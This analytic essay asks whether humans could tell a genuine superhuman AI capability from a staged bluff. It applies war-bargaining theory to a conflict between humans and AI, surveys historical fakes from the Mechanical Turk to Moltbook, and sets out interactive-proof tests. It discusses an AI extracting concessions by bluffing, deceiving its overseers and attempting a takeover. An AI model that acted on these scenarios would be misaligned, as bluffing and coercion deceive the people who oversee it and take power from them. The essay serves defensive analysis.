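# Could humans tell a genuine superhuman AI capability from a staged bluff?

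## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI system has a superhuman capability if it reliably performs some stated task well beyond the best human individuals or teams. Chess programs have had one for decades, and anyone who doubts it can check by playing one. Other capabilities are harder to test. Suppose someone announces that an AI system can break into any power grid in the country, offers some evidence, and asks the government for concessions. The officials who must respond cannot break into power grids themselves. They rely on screens, logs and advisers, all of which the other side may have influenced. They have to decide whether the capability is real or staged, and a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences for them.

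The *sender* is whoever makes such a display, and the *audience* is the people who must judge it and act on their judgement. The sender could be an AI system bargaining on its own behalf, and the theory below mostly concerns that case. Today the sender is usually a company that wants investment, customers or influence over regulation, and it seldom asks anyone to surrender anything. The same reasoning applies to companies, though the stakes are lower.

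In the example, the claim is that the system can break into any grid. The *display*, meaning anything the sender shows as evidence of what the system can do, might be a blackout in one town at an hour named beforehand. The audience has to infer the claim from the display, and that inference can fail even when the blackout was real. An accomplice at the substation may have thrown a switch. Or the system may have caused the blackout, but by attacking the one utility that had left its control software unpatched for ten years. The first case is a *bluff*, in which the sender arranges the display so that the audience will credit the system with a capability it lacks. The second may be a bluff or an honest overestimate, and it matters a good deal who picked the town. If the audience picked it after hearing the claim, and the sender could not have prepared for it, the display answered a *challenge*.

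### Bargaining in the shadow of a fight

A stronger party may have reason to display its strength rather than simply take what it wants, because fighting destroys things both sides value. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that both sides would therefore do better to agree on roughly the division a war would produce, without fighting. In his example, two parties are to divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

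The general version represents the stake as a line from 0 to 1. Party A would win a war with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting leaves A worse off by *a* and B by *b*, measured in shares of the stake. A will therefore accept any share of at least *p* − *a*, and B will concede up to *p* + *b*. The bargaining range is the interval between these two points. It exists whenever *a* or *b* is greater than zero, provided the parties can divide the stake, neither is risk-seeking, and they agree on *p*.

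The last condition is the most likely to fail. If each party to the $100 is certain that it would win, each holds out for $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational parties often cannot resolve this disagreement by sharing what they know, because each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, since a party that looks stronger gets a better deal.

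His historical case is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to well over one. Japan had a much better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that outsiders had hardly seen fight. The Tsar's government, sure of its strength, did not match Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Announcing the quality of the Japanese army would have achieved nothing, since the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining how Japan meant to win might have been more persuasive, but it would also have made winning less likely, a problem discussed in a later section.

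### Humans and AI systems as the two parties

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities, and argues that information failures are especially likely in such a conflict.

Part of Goldstein's case concerns measurement. Researchers commonly score AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but there is no obvious way to convert a score into a probability of winning a conflict. Developers train these systems rather than programming them line by line, so they have little insight into how a system will pursue a goal. A system that behaves predictably in tests may also do something surprising elsewhere. The rest concerns novelty. Human rivals often have earlier wars to learn from and some idea of each other's arsenals, but humans and AI systems have never fought a war.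 Such a war might depend more on access to information and control of networks than on territory. Biological weapons might not affect the AI systems, which could also make decisions far faster than humans.

Goldstein concedes that difficulty of measurement does not by itself produce disagreement, because both sides might be equally unsure and settle on the same odds. But he gives three other reasons to expect their estimates to diverge. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same data differently. People in power may refuse to regard an AI system as an opponent at all, and in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. Either side may also bluff, more effectively than usual because the audience has so little other evidence.

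The point about human overconfidence is a guess about future attitudes, and an anxious public could instead credit a mediocre system with powers it lacks. The point about different ways of analysing data seems more serious, because it is hard to fit into Fearon's framework. Fearon adopts a strict notion of rationality, under which parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so full disclosure would end the disagreement. Disclosure does much less for an audience that cannot follow the evidence. If a developer handed over every numerical parameter in a model, officials would still have to run the model and judge its outputs.

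### A worked example

Suppose an AI system's true chance of winning a war against humans is 0.9, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. The AI would accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the stake. Humans who knew its strength would expect 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so they would prefer any settlement that left them a share. If the AI took 0.85, for example, they would keep 0.15.

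Now suppose the humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.5. They expect 0.4 from a war and will concede at most 0.6. The AI holds out for 0.8, so no deal exists, and the two sides fight even though each has reasoned correctly from what it believes. The result does not depend on how the costs are counted. Goldstein represents them as a single fraction of the stake that war destroys. If that fraction is 0.2, the AI's minimum falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is still more than the 0.6 the humans will give.

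If the humans believe a display, their estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes a deal possible where there was none. In this case a truthful display benefits both sides, and humans who refuse on principle to believe any display harm themselves.

The same display is worth even more to a weak AI. Take one whose true chance is 0.5. If the humans know this, the bargain lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If it can put on the strong system's display and have the humans believe it, it can ask for 0.8 or more, and they hand over at least 0.2 beyond the most they would have conceded had they known the truth. (How often a weak sender should try this depends on what happens when the audience calls the bluff, which belongs to a later section.)

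Claims of strength carry little information because weak senders can make them too. If an audience conceded more to senders who announced great strength, every sender would announce it, and the announcement would no longer distinguish the strong from the weak. Fearon proves a version of this for a state that can announce, at no cost, what it would fight over. Except in equilibria where the opponent picks its demands at random, the opponent makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the state had announced nothing. He allows exceptions when the parties deal with each other often enough for reputation to matter, and when the announcement is costly to make, a case covered in its own section.

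A better negotiating procedure does not solve the problem either. Baliga and Sjöström's survey of the formal literature, *Causes of War* (2024), considers every way two parties might bargain when one has private information about its strength. If a strong party could get a large share without fighting, a weak one could pose as strong and get it too. The procedure must therefore attach some risk of war to the larger share. With the numbers used here, their theorem applies whenever the audience puts the probability that the sender is strong below one half. If that probability is 10 per cent, a strong sender ends up at war at least 47 per cent of the time under any procedure that both sides would accept.

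This bleak result assumes that the sender can produce no verifiable evidence of its strength. The assumption would be false if a strong sender could give a display that a weak sender could not reproduce. Most of what follows examines whether such displays exist for capabilities the audience lacks.

### Where the bargaining picture gives out

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He observes that humans do not negotiate with the ant-hills they step on, and that models of strategic conflict become less interesting as the disparity in power grows. In the formula, as *p* approaches 1 and the AI's own cost of fighting approaches 0, the least it will accept approaches the whole stake, leaving nothing to negotiate. The model therefore applies to a far more capable system only while that system would still lose something by fighting, perhaps because it depends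 on power stations and chip factories that a war would wreck, or on people to run them. A request for concessions is thus weak evidence that the sender cannot take everything without loss, since a party that could would have little reason to ask.

A display that is believed does not guarantee peace either. Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. Suppose the stake is divided anew each period, each period counts 0.9 as much as the one before, and the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will be 0.9 from the next period on. If the stake is worth 1 in the first period, its total value over all periods is 10. Humans who fight at once, losing 0.1 to the fighting, expect 4.9. Humans who keep the peace expect at most 1.81, because they get at best the entire stake this period and then about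 0.09 in each later one, when the AI uses its new strength to demand the rest. On these numbers, a display that convinces humans the AI will grow stronger gives them a reason to attack immediately.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that no stable cooperative outcome exists in its model if an AI system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because a rational policymaker foresees the attempt and moves to shut the system down first. This result depends heavily on the system's goals. A system whose objectives penalise harm to humans has no incentive to attempt a takeover, but a display of capability reveals little about whether the system has such objectives.

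Even with every number filled in, the model does not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance. That limitation is tolerable here because the model still shows why a sender wants to be believed and why an audience cannot take the sender's word.

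### Two errors, and the weight of a display

The audience makes a *false acceptance* if it believes a bluff and a *false rejection* if it disbelieves a real capability. In the worked example, a false acceptance leads the humans to concede at least 0.2 of the stake needlessly, and a false rejection leads them into a war from which they expect to gain nothing.

July 1914 is close to a case of false rejection, though it concerned Russia's willingness to fight more than its strength. German leaders received several indications from St Petersburg that Russia would go to war rather than let Austria crush Serbia. These warnings were sincere, but the Germans knew that Russia had a motive to give them whether or not they were true. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and according to Fearon the warnings had little effect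 on what the leadership believed.

An audience can avoid falling for bluffs by disbelieving every display, or avoid mistakenly fighting a stronger party by believing every display, but each policy exposes it to the other error. How sure it should be before giving way depends on how much harm each error would do, which a later section covers. How much a display should change its confidence depends instead on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the display if the capability is real, divided by its probability if the sender is bluffing. The audience should multiply its prior odds that the capability is real by this ratio to get its new odds.

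Suppose the audience starts with a 10 per cent probability that the sender is strong, which is odds of 1 to 9. If it then sees a display with a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds become 100 to 9, and the probability rises to 100/109, or about 92 per cent. The table applies other ratios to the worked example, in which a strong AI wins with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.5.

| Likelihood ratio of the display | Probability that the sender is strong | Most the humans would concede |
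|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 |

A strong AI accepts no less than 0.8, so the two sides reach no deal if the display's ratio is below 9, however vivid the display was.

The numerator of the ratio cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can be large only if the denominator is small. The denominator is the chance that a sender without the capability could have produced the same display. The vividness of the display does not enter the calculation. Spectacular footage has a ratio near 1 if any competent effects studio could make it, while a column of digits may have a very large ratio if nobody without the capability could have written it down. A test has *soundness* when a sender without the capability almost never passes it. If such a sender passes one time in a hundred and a capable sender always passes,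 a pass has a ratio of 100. If the capable sender passes only half the time, the ratio is still 50.

Ratios from several displays multiply only if a sender who had faked the first would find the next one just as hard to fake. Two independent displays with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100, but ten recordings that passed through the same editor may be hardly stronger evidence than one. In practice, the audience knows least about the denominator, which is how often a bluffer could have produced a given display, because estimating it requires knowing the ways to stage that display.

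## How a display of power can be staged

A sender without the claimed capability can still put on a convincing display in at least five ways. It can hide human helpers, prepare a problem together with its answer, show only its successes, inflate a count, or perform a real feat and offer it as proof of some other power. Conjurers, swindlers and armies have used these methods for centuries, and all of them can work on people who are watching in person. A later section covers fabricated video, which can imitate any of them. Each method has a particular question that exposes it, so an audience that knows the methods knows what to ask.

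### Hidden human help

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Empress Maria Theresa the Mechanical Turk, a life-size figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet and appeared to play strong chess. Before each game the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to reveal clockwork and empty space. A chess master inside slid out of view on a moving seat as the doors opened, then worked the figure's arm from below. Exhibitors toured the Turk for 84 years, and it won most of its games. Many spectators suspected a hidden player, but nobody published an accurate account of the mechanism until 1857, after a fire had destroyed the machine.

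Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a true chess machine would play perfectly, so one that sometimes made mistakes must contain a person. There was a person inside, but Poe's premise was false, since modern chess programs make mistakes and still beat every human. People who do not know how a capability would work are poorly placed to guess how it would fail. Better evidence came from two youths in Baltimore, who reported seeing the chess player William Schlumberger climb out of the box.

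Searching the box would have exposed the Turk but not Mephisto, a chess-playing figure first shown in London in 1878, whose operator sat in another room. To find out whether anyone can communicate with a machine while it performs, testers therefore need to cut every connection and see whether it carries on.

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked without outside control. One guest, Robert Scoble, had already posted that a human was assisting remotely. When someone asked how he knew, he replied, "I asked" (Deseret News, 2024). Fortune (2025) quotes one robot's answer to a guest: "Today,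 I'm assisted by a human".

Asking worked because the person speaking through the robot told the truth, and an operator in a serious bluff would not. Elon Musk has since described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". He may well be right, but a company with a hidden operator could say the same. A display can also mix real and assisted behaviour. Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* reports that an engineer told Scoble that AI controlled the walking. A guest who correctly judged the walking to be genuine might have wrongly assumed that the conversation was too.

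People hidden behind a supposed AI cannot exceed human ability. A chess master concealed in a machine's cabinet still plays master-level chess. If the claimed capability is superhuman, human help has to be less direct. Fifty specialists might spend a year on a result that the sender attributes to an hour of machine time, or an accomplice might supply access, for example by throwing a switch at a substation.

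People can also pose as the AI. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that act with some independence on a user's behalf), opened in January 2026. Within days, posts in which agents appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion and declare humanity obsolete had spread worldwide. People posing as bots posted many of the viral comments, and the real bots acted on human prompts, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told the Associated Press that the content was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a human had chosen (Fortune, 2026). This last kind is the hardest to classify because the agent did write the post, but only at its owner's request.

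Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from agents' independent activity. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so an unattended agent should post fairly regularly, while an owner who keeps intervening should make the posts less regular. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0, which Li treats as human-influenced. Li traced none of six viral themes to a clearly autonomous account, though for two of them Li could not classify the first account to post from its timing.

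This measure is rough. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.71 and so miss the autonomous category even if nobody touched it. An anti-human manifesto's first author scored 0.88, which is equally consistent with such an agent and with a meddling owner. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. But Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that the autonomous accounts did. *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, concludes that AI wrote most of the sample but that the few human posts drew a disproportionate share of the conversation. If that holds more widely, a reader who saw only the famous posts would have seen a much more staged Moltbook than one who sampled posts at random.

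### A problem prepared together with its answer

Multiplying 10,007 by 10,009 takes a minute with pencil and paper. Finding those two prime factors by hand, given only their product, 100,160,063, takes much longer. The gap grows rapidly as the numbers get longer. A laptop can find two 400-digit primes and multiply them in seconds, but no publicly known method would let today's computers recover the primes from the product within a human lifetime.

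A sender can seem able to factor enormous numbers by picking the primes itself. It multiplies them, publishes the product as a challenge, and announces the factors a week later. Anyone can multiply the factors and confirm that they are correct. But a sender with no special ability could do the same, so the display has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of the ability.

Physicists have done something like this without intending to deceive anyone. Quantum computers should in theory factor large numbers quickly, and several laboratories had reported using them to factor small ones. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo pointed out in *Nature* that these experiments used simplifications that required knowing the factors in advance. They showed that if experimenters may use the answer in this way, the calculation can always be reduced to the equivalent of flipping coins,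 so the size of the number doesn't indicate how hard the experiment was. Other physicists could make this criticism because the laboratories had published their methods, which a bluffer would keep secret.

The same trick works for more threatening displays. A sender could slip a flaw into a widely used program and have its AI system "discover" the flaw a year later. It could also pay human hackers to spend months getting inside one electricity company's network, then announce that the AI system will break into that company within the hour. Both displays depend on the sender choosing the problem in advance, so if the sender chose the problem, the audience should ask for another. The next section explains how to choose one well.

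### Selected successes

Suppose a swindler who knows nothing about where a share price is heading writes to 1,024 people. The swindler tells half of them that the price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week the swindler drops the 512 who saw a wrong prediction and divides the rest in the same way. After ten rounds and 2,046 messages, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

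Anyone who hears of this person's experience should give the ten hits no weight as evidence of foresight, because the scheme was certain to produce one such witness. The recipient herself has to weigh two factors. A swindler had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing ten hits to any particular person on the list, including her. But if a genuine forecaster would write to only one stranger, while a swindler writes to 1,024, she was also 1,024 times as likely to hear from a given swindler as from a given forecaster. These factors cancel, so her ten hits leave her with the odds she should have started from, the ratio of genuine forecasters to swindlers in the world.

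The British illusionist Derren Brown carried out a version of the scheme for a 2008 television programme, *The System*. He used horse races with six runners, so he needed 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 people to be sure that one would receive five winners in a row. In the same programme he tossed ten heads in a row on camera, by filming for hours until the run came up. A fair coin takes 2,046 tosses on average to produce such a run.

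When swindlers sent the predictions by post, they had to pay for every letter and keep careful lists. Email made the messages nearly free. A language model can now also word each one differently, refer to the recipient's job and interests, and answer replies, so two recipients who compare notes may not realise they are dealing with the same sender. A swindler who started with 1,048,576 people would give one of them twenty correct predictions in a row.

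Personalisation does not let the sender choose which recipient will see only correct predictions, so the chance of convincing one particular minister is still one in 1,024. The scheme works when any convert will do, for instance any one of several thousand officials, journalists and executives who might then vouch for the sender. A sender could get round this limit by approaching the minister under many different names, each with its own series of predictions, and dropping each name once one of its predictions fails.

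A sender can also mislead an audience through a simpler form of selection, by showing only an AI system's successes. If the system succeeds at an attack once in a hundred attempts, a sender who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An audience that sees only this success might think the system is reliable. That mistake is serious if the first failure of a real attack would raise the alarm, but less so if the attacker can fail 299 times unnoticed, because one success may be enough. The audience should ask how many attempts the sender made and what happened in the others, and should prefer predictions that the sender published in one place, for everyone, before the event.

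### Inflated numbers

In July 1955 the Soviet Union held an air show at Tushino airfield near Moscow. In the usual telling, ten of the new Bison jet bombers flew past the stands, circled back out of sight, and returned with eight more, so Western observers counted 28 aircraft when there were 18. American analysts then projected a fleet of hundreds. Fear of a "bomber gap" followed, and the United States built far more bombers.

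Accounts differ considerably in their details. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes the same ten aircraft, a mix of Bison and Bear bombers, flying over the reviewing stand six times. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* (2026), a popular account, describes "wave after wave" of bombers, many of them the same few aircraft flying past again.

A more serious difficulty is that the alarm began before the show. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a declassified American intelligence document, reports that observers saw as many as ten of the bombers in the air at once on 27 April 1955, during rehearsals for the May Day parade. The previous year's parade had featured one. The US Air Force inferred from the ten planes that at least 17 existed, estimated when production must have begun, and calculated that Soviet factories would have built 247 by the end of 1957. In May, the magazine *Aviation Week* told its readers that every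 American should be shocked by the growth of Soviet air power, according to the newspaper report *NEW RUSSIAN PLANES*.

The ten aircraft seen together in formation were real, since circling cannot make the same plane appear twice at once. The audience inflated the estimate by extrapolating from them. The CIA's *SOVIET AVIATION SHOW OFF PLANS* (1955) records Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto boasting that the coming display would "make US airpower look obsolete". This is some evidence that Moscow wanted to impress, which makes a deliberate trick in July plausible. If there was a trick, it added to an estimate that was already far too high, since Soviet factories built only 93 of the bombers before production ended in 1963.

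Analysts corrected the estimate by looking where the bombers would have to be. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane, reproduced in *Metz, France*, flights in July 1956 photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, though the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Other accounts say instead that one of those flights photographed thirty Bisons at a single airfield, and that analysts multiplied this number by the number of Soviet bases, not realising they had seen the entire fleet. In either version, the useful question was whether anyone had counted the whole force, or at least a fair sample of it, rather than just the part on view.

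Moltbook had an inflated count too. Its operators claimed 1.5 million agents, but Li reports that researchers at the security company Wiz traced these to about 17,000 human accounts. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reports that the security researcher Gal Nagli claimed his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of users. An AI sender could similarly announce that a million copies of a system are ready to act. Account names are easy to create, but running a million copies at once would take a great many processors and a lot of electricity, so an audience would do better to measure those.

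### A real feat offered as proof of another power

In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had stopped bringing his crew food. His almanac predicted a total eclipse of the moon on 29 February. He summoned the local leaders and told them that his God was angry with them and would show it in the moon that night. When the eclipse came, they begged him to intercede. He withdrew until he judged that the shadow was about to pass, then announced that God had forgiven them, and the islanders began bringing food again. The story comes from the Spanish side, mainly from Columbus's son Ferdinand, who was there as a boy, so it is uncertain how frightened the islanders really were.

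The eclipse was real, and Columbus did know something his audience did not, but predicting the eclipse did not mean he could influence its cause. The islanders could have exposed the bluff by asking him to darken the moon again the following night.

In 1856, the French government sent the conjurer Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin to Algeria to outdo the marabouts, Muslim holy men who French officials believed were using reputed miracles to encourage revolt. In his best-known trick, he invited a strong man on stage to lift a small chest, which the man did easily. Robert-Houdin then declared that he had taken away the man's strength. An electromagnet under the stage gripped the iron in the base of the chest, and the man strained in vain to lift it until an electric shock through the handle sent him running. The chest really was immovable, but the man was as strong as ever and could have shown it by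 lifting something else.

Most of what people repeat about the mission, including the audience's terror, comes from Robert-Houdin's own memoir, which historians treat with caution. Most now think he invented Torrini, the travelling conjurer he claimed as his teacher. He and the officials who sent him also had good reason to portray the Algerians as credulous and the mission as a triumph. Contemporary newspapers confirm that he performed in Algiers, but there is little sign that he pacified anyone, and the French army fought a major campaign in the Kabylia region the next year. Robert-Houdin also writes that interpreters afterwards explained to the audience that his miracles were only skill, so even by his own account the episode was not a simple bluff.

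This method is the most likely of the five to mislead an audience about AI, because current systems can do many impressive things that have no direct bearing on a conflict. A sender might show that its system can prove theorems that no living mathematician can, let the audience confirm every proof, and then demand concessions on the ground that such a system could obviously disable an army. The system might be able to do that, but the proofs would only be evidence of its mathematical ability. The audience would still have to ask what disabling an army requires (access to networks, reliable information, machines or people to act on its plans) and which of those requirements the display had tested.

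### Would a perfect bluff be a superhuman feat?

There is an argument that the audience doesn't need to care whether a display of power is real or staged. If an AI system could fool every government and every expert on Earth with a staged display, that would itself be a superhuman achievement. So the system is superhuman either way, and humans should give way to it.

A bluff usually has to fool only the people making a decision, and only until they decide, which may take just a few days. Fooling experts who are looking for the wrong thing doesn't take great intelligence either. Around 1980 two teenage conjurers, working with the magician James Randi, persuaded researchers at a university laboratory in St Louis that they had psychic powers. The researchers had scientific training and time to investigate, but little experience of people who cheat. The operators of the Mechanical Turk, a supposed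 chess-playing machine, concealed how it worked for decades by hiding a man inside. If an audience can't find a trick, that shows only that any trick is too well hidden for them to find with their present tools, and human conjurers have often hidden tricks that well.

Even if the deception were beyond any human, it would not show that the sender could win a conflict, which is what the sender claimed. Skill at deception might help, since an AI system that deceives well could turn allies against each other or talk its way into secure places. But winning might also require the system to keep its own power supply running under attack, which deception alone would not achieve.

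The earlier bargaining example gives some idea of how much the difference matters. It had a strong AI with a 0.9 chance of winning and a weak one with a 0.5 chance. Suppose there is also a third kind, which is superb at deception but otherwise weak, and that its skill raises its chance of winning to 0.6. If the humans initially see a 10 per cent chance that they face the strong AI, 10 per cent that they face the deceiver and 80 per cent that they face the ordinary weak AI, the AI's average chance of winning is 0.55. The humans would also lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting, so they would concede up to 0.65 of it.

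The humans now see a display that only the first two kinds of system could have produced. Each becomes 50 per cent likely, the average chance of winning rises to 0.75, and the humans should concede up to 0.85. If they accepted the argument that a superhuman deceiver is as good as a superhuman fighter, they would use 0.9 for both and be willing to concede everything. The deceiver's 0.6 chance of winning is an invented value, and a higher one would narrow the gap between the two concessions. The argument succeeds completely only if the deceiver is as likely to win as the strong system, which is what the display was supposed to establish.

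The way a display was faked can make it more or less likely that the sender has real power. Ten lucky predictions sent to a minister are almost no evidence that the sender could win a war. But an AI system that faked a national blackout by falsifying the readings in every control room would probably have had to break into every control room's systems first, and could then have caused a real blackout.

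## Checking answers one could not have found

Most people can check a finished Sudoku in a couple of minutes, even if they could never have solved it. Humans can test a claimed superhuman ability in the same way if they can set problems, such as factoring large numbers, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose the audience asks for the prime factors of 8,633. Someone who knows no shortcut can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will reach the first factor, 89, on the twenty-fourth attempt. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633. For an 800-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding the factors is hopeless by any published method that runs on today's computers.

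The audience has to choose the number, because a sender who chose it could have started from the factors. The audience could multiply two large primes of its own. The product would be hard to factor with known methods, but a sender who is good at breaking into computers could steal the primes from the audience's files. Alternatively, the audience could generate a number of several hundred digits at random, so that there is no answer to steal. A random number usually has some small factors, which anyone can find and divide out, and what remains is occasionally easy to factor, so the audience should set several such numbers. It can also check that the sender has factored each one completely, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime.

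If the factors multiply to the right number, they are correct, however cunning the sender is. It is less certain that they were hard to find. The school method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps, whereas the steps in the fastest known method of factoring an *n*-digit number grow roughly as 2 raised to the cube root of *n* (Aaronson, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011). But nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. A sender who passed might have discovered a short and simple one, or secretly built a large quantum computer. The ability to factor large numbers would be alarming in itself, because much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody having it, but it would not show that the sender is intelligent in general.

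Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A method whose steps double each time *n* grows by one soon becomes useless. At *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2 to the power *n* needs about 10³⁰. The class *NP* consists, roughly, of the problems for which an efficient method can recognise a correct solution, however hard it is to find one. Factoring, jigsaws and Sudoku are all in NP. Almost all theorists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved efficiently, but the million-dollar prize for settling the question is still unclaimed. Aaronson compares the alternative, in which every NP problem can be solved efficiently, to a world where anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

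This kind of test suits claims that something exists, because the sender can produce the thing. It is harder to apply when the sender claims that a certain puzzle has no solution, or that no attack can get past a certain defence, because there is nothing obvious to hand over. The audience can test some of these claims by asking the sender questions instead.

### Questioning a sender who knows more

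Six points can be joined by lines to form either a hexagon or two separate triangles. Mathematicians call such drawings *graphs*, and count two graphs as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The hexagon and the pair of triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but they are different graphs because only the hexagon has a path along its lines between any two points.

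With 10,000 points in each graph, the difference may be much harder to see. A sender could prove that two such graphs are the same by supplying the relabelling that turns one into the other. To prove that they differ, it could in principle check that every relabelling fails, but the number of relabellings has 35,660 digits.

Aaronson describes a better method, devised by the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. The audience tosses a coin in private to pick one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random, and gives the scrambled copy to the sender, who has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a sender with enough computing power can always work out which one the copy matches. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, and even an infinitely intelligent sender can only guess.

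A sender who falsely claims that the graphs differ therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and passes 20 rounds in a row with a probability of about one in a million. An honest and capable sender always passes, so 20 correct answers favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of about a million. The audience does not need to be able to compare the graphs itself.

All of this depends on the coin toss staying secret. As Aaronson notes, a sender who could look into the audience's study would answer every question correctly even if the graphs were the same. If the audience thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a bluffer could look, the likelihood ratio for 20 rounds falls from about a million to about 1,000. Another thousand rounds would hardly raise it, because a bluffer who can see the coin never fails.

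The evidence is also hard to pass on. The audience tossed the coins and therefore knew the right answers, so it could have written a perfect record of the conversation without the sender. A minister who had questioned the sender would have good reason to be convinced, but a sceptical colleague who saw only the transcript would have to trust the minister.

This test matters because the same approach works for far harder problems. Nobody would use the test itself on a superhuman AI system, because ordinary software can already compare almost any two graphs that arise in practice.

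### A proof about perfect chess

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson imagined a superintelligent alien. We would expect it to beat every human at chess. More surprisingly, it could also prove to us how perfect play ends, for instance in a win for White or a draw, through a short conversation that required only small calculations from us.

In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson credits an earlier version to the computer scientist Steven Rudich. In it, a bearded man on a street corner claims to be God. His evidence is that nobody can possibly beat him when he plays White. A bystander objects that the crowd could never confirm this by playing, because there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. The bystander is right about the number of games, but the crowd doesn't have to play them to confirm the claim.

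Both stories rest on IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem that two classes of problems are the same. *IP* contains the problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy sender can prove the answer to a much weaker audience by replying to its questions. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe.

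The proof turns logic into algebra by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. These formulas agree with ordinary logic when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers, such as *x* = 5, so the audience can ask many more questions.

Suppose the sender claims that "*x* or *y*" is true in exactly three of the four possible cases. An audience could check four cases itself, but with 300 variables there would be more cases than atoms in the observable universe. The audience asks the sender to add up the formula *x* + *y* − *xy* for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open. The honest reply is *x* + 1. The audience tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3. Then it picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The sender's reply gives 6, so if the sender was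 honest, 5 + *y* − 5*y* should also add up to 6 over the two values of *y*. It does, because *y* = 0 gives 5 and *y* = 1 gives 1. With more variables, the audience would repeat the question for each one and calculate the value of the original formula only once, at the end.

Now suppose the sender claims that all four cases are true. Its reply must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 4, such as 2*x* + 1. The audience accepts only straight lines here, and two different lines cross at most once. This one meets the honest line, *x* + 1, only at *x* = 0. At *x* = 5 the false reply gives 11, while the true total is 6, so the audience catches the lie. If the audience picks *x* at random from a million numbers, the sender has one chance in a million of escaping. With 300 variables and a formula this simple, the sender would get 300 such chances, or about 3 in 10,000 in total. The audience could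 reduce that by picking from a larger range.

The audience must choose its number after the sender has replied, and the sender must not be able to predict it. A liar who knew the number would be 5 could have sent (8*x* + 14)/9. This adds up to 4 over *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, as the lie requires, and also gives the true value of 6 at *x* = 5, so the liar could answer honestly from then on and never be caught. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* explains that an audience that uses no randomness can settle no harder problems with a conversation than without one.

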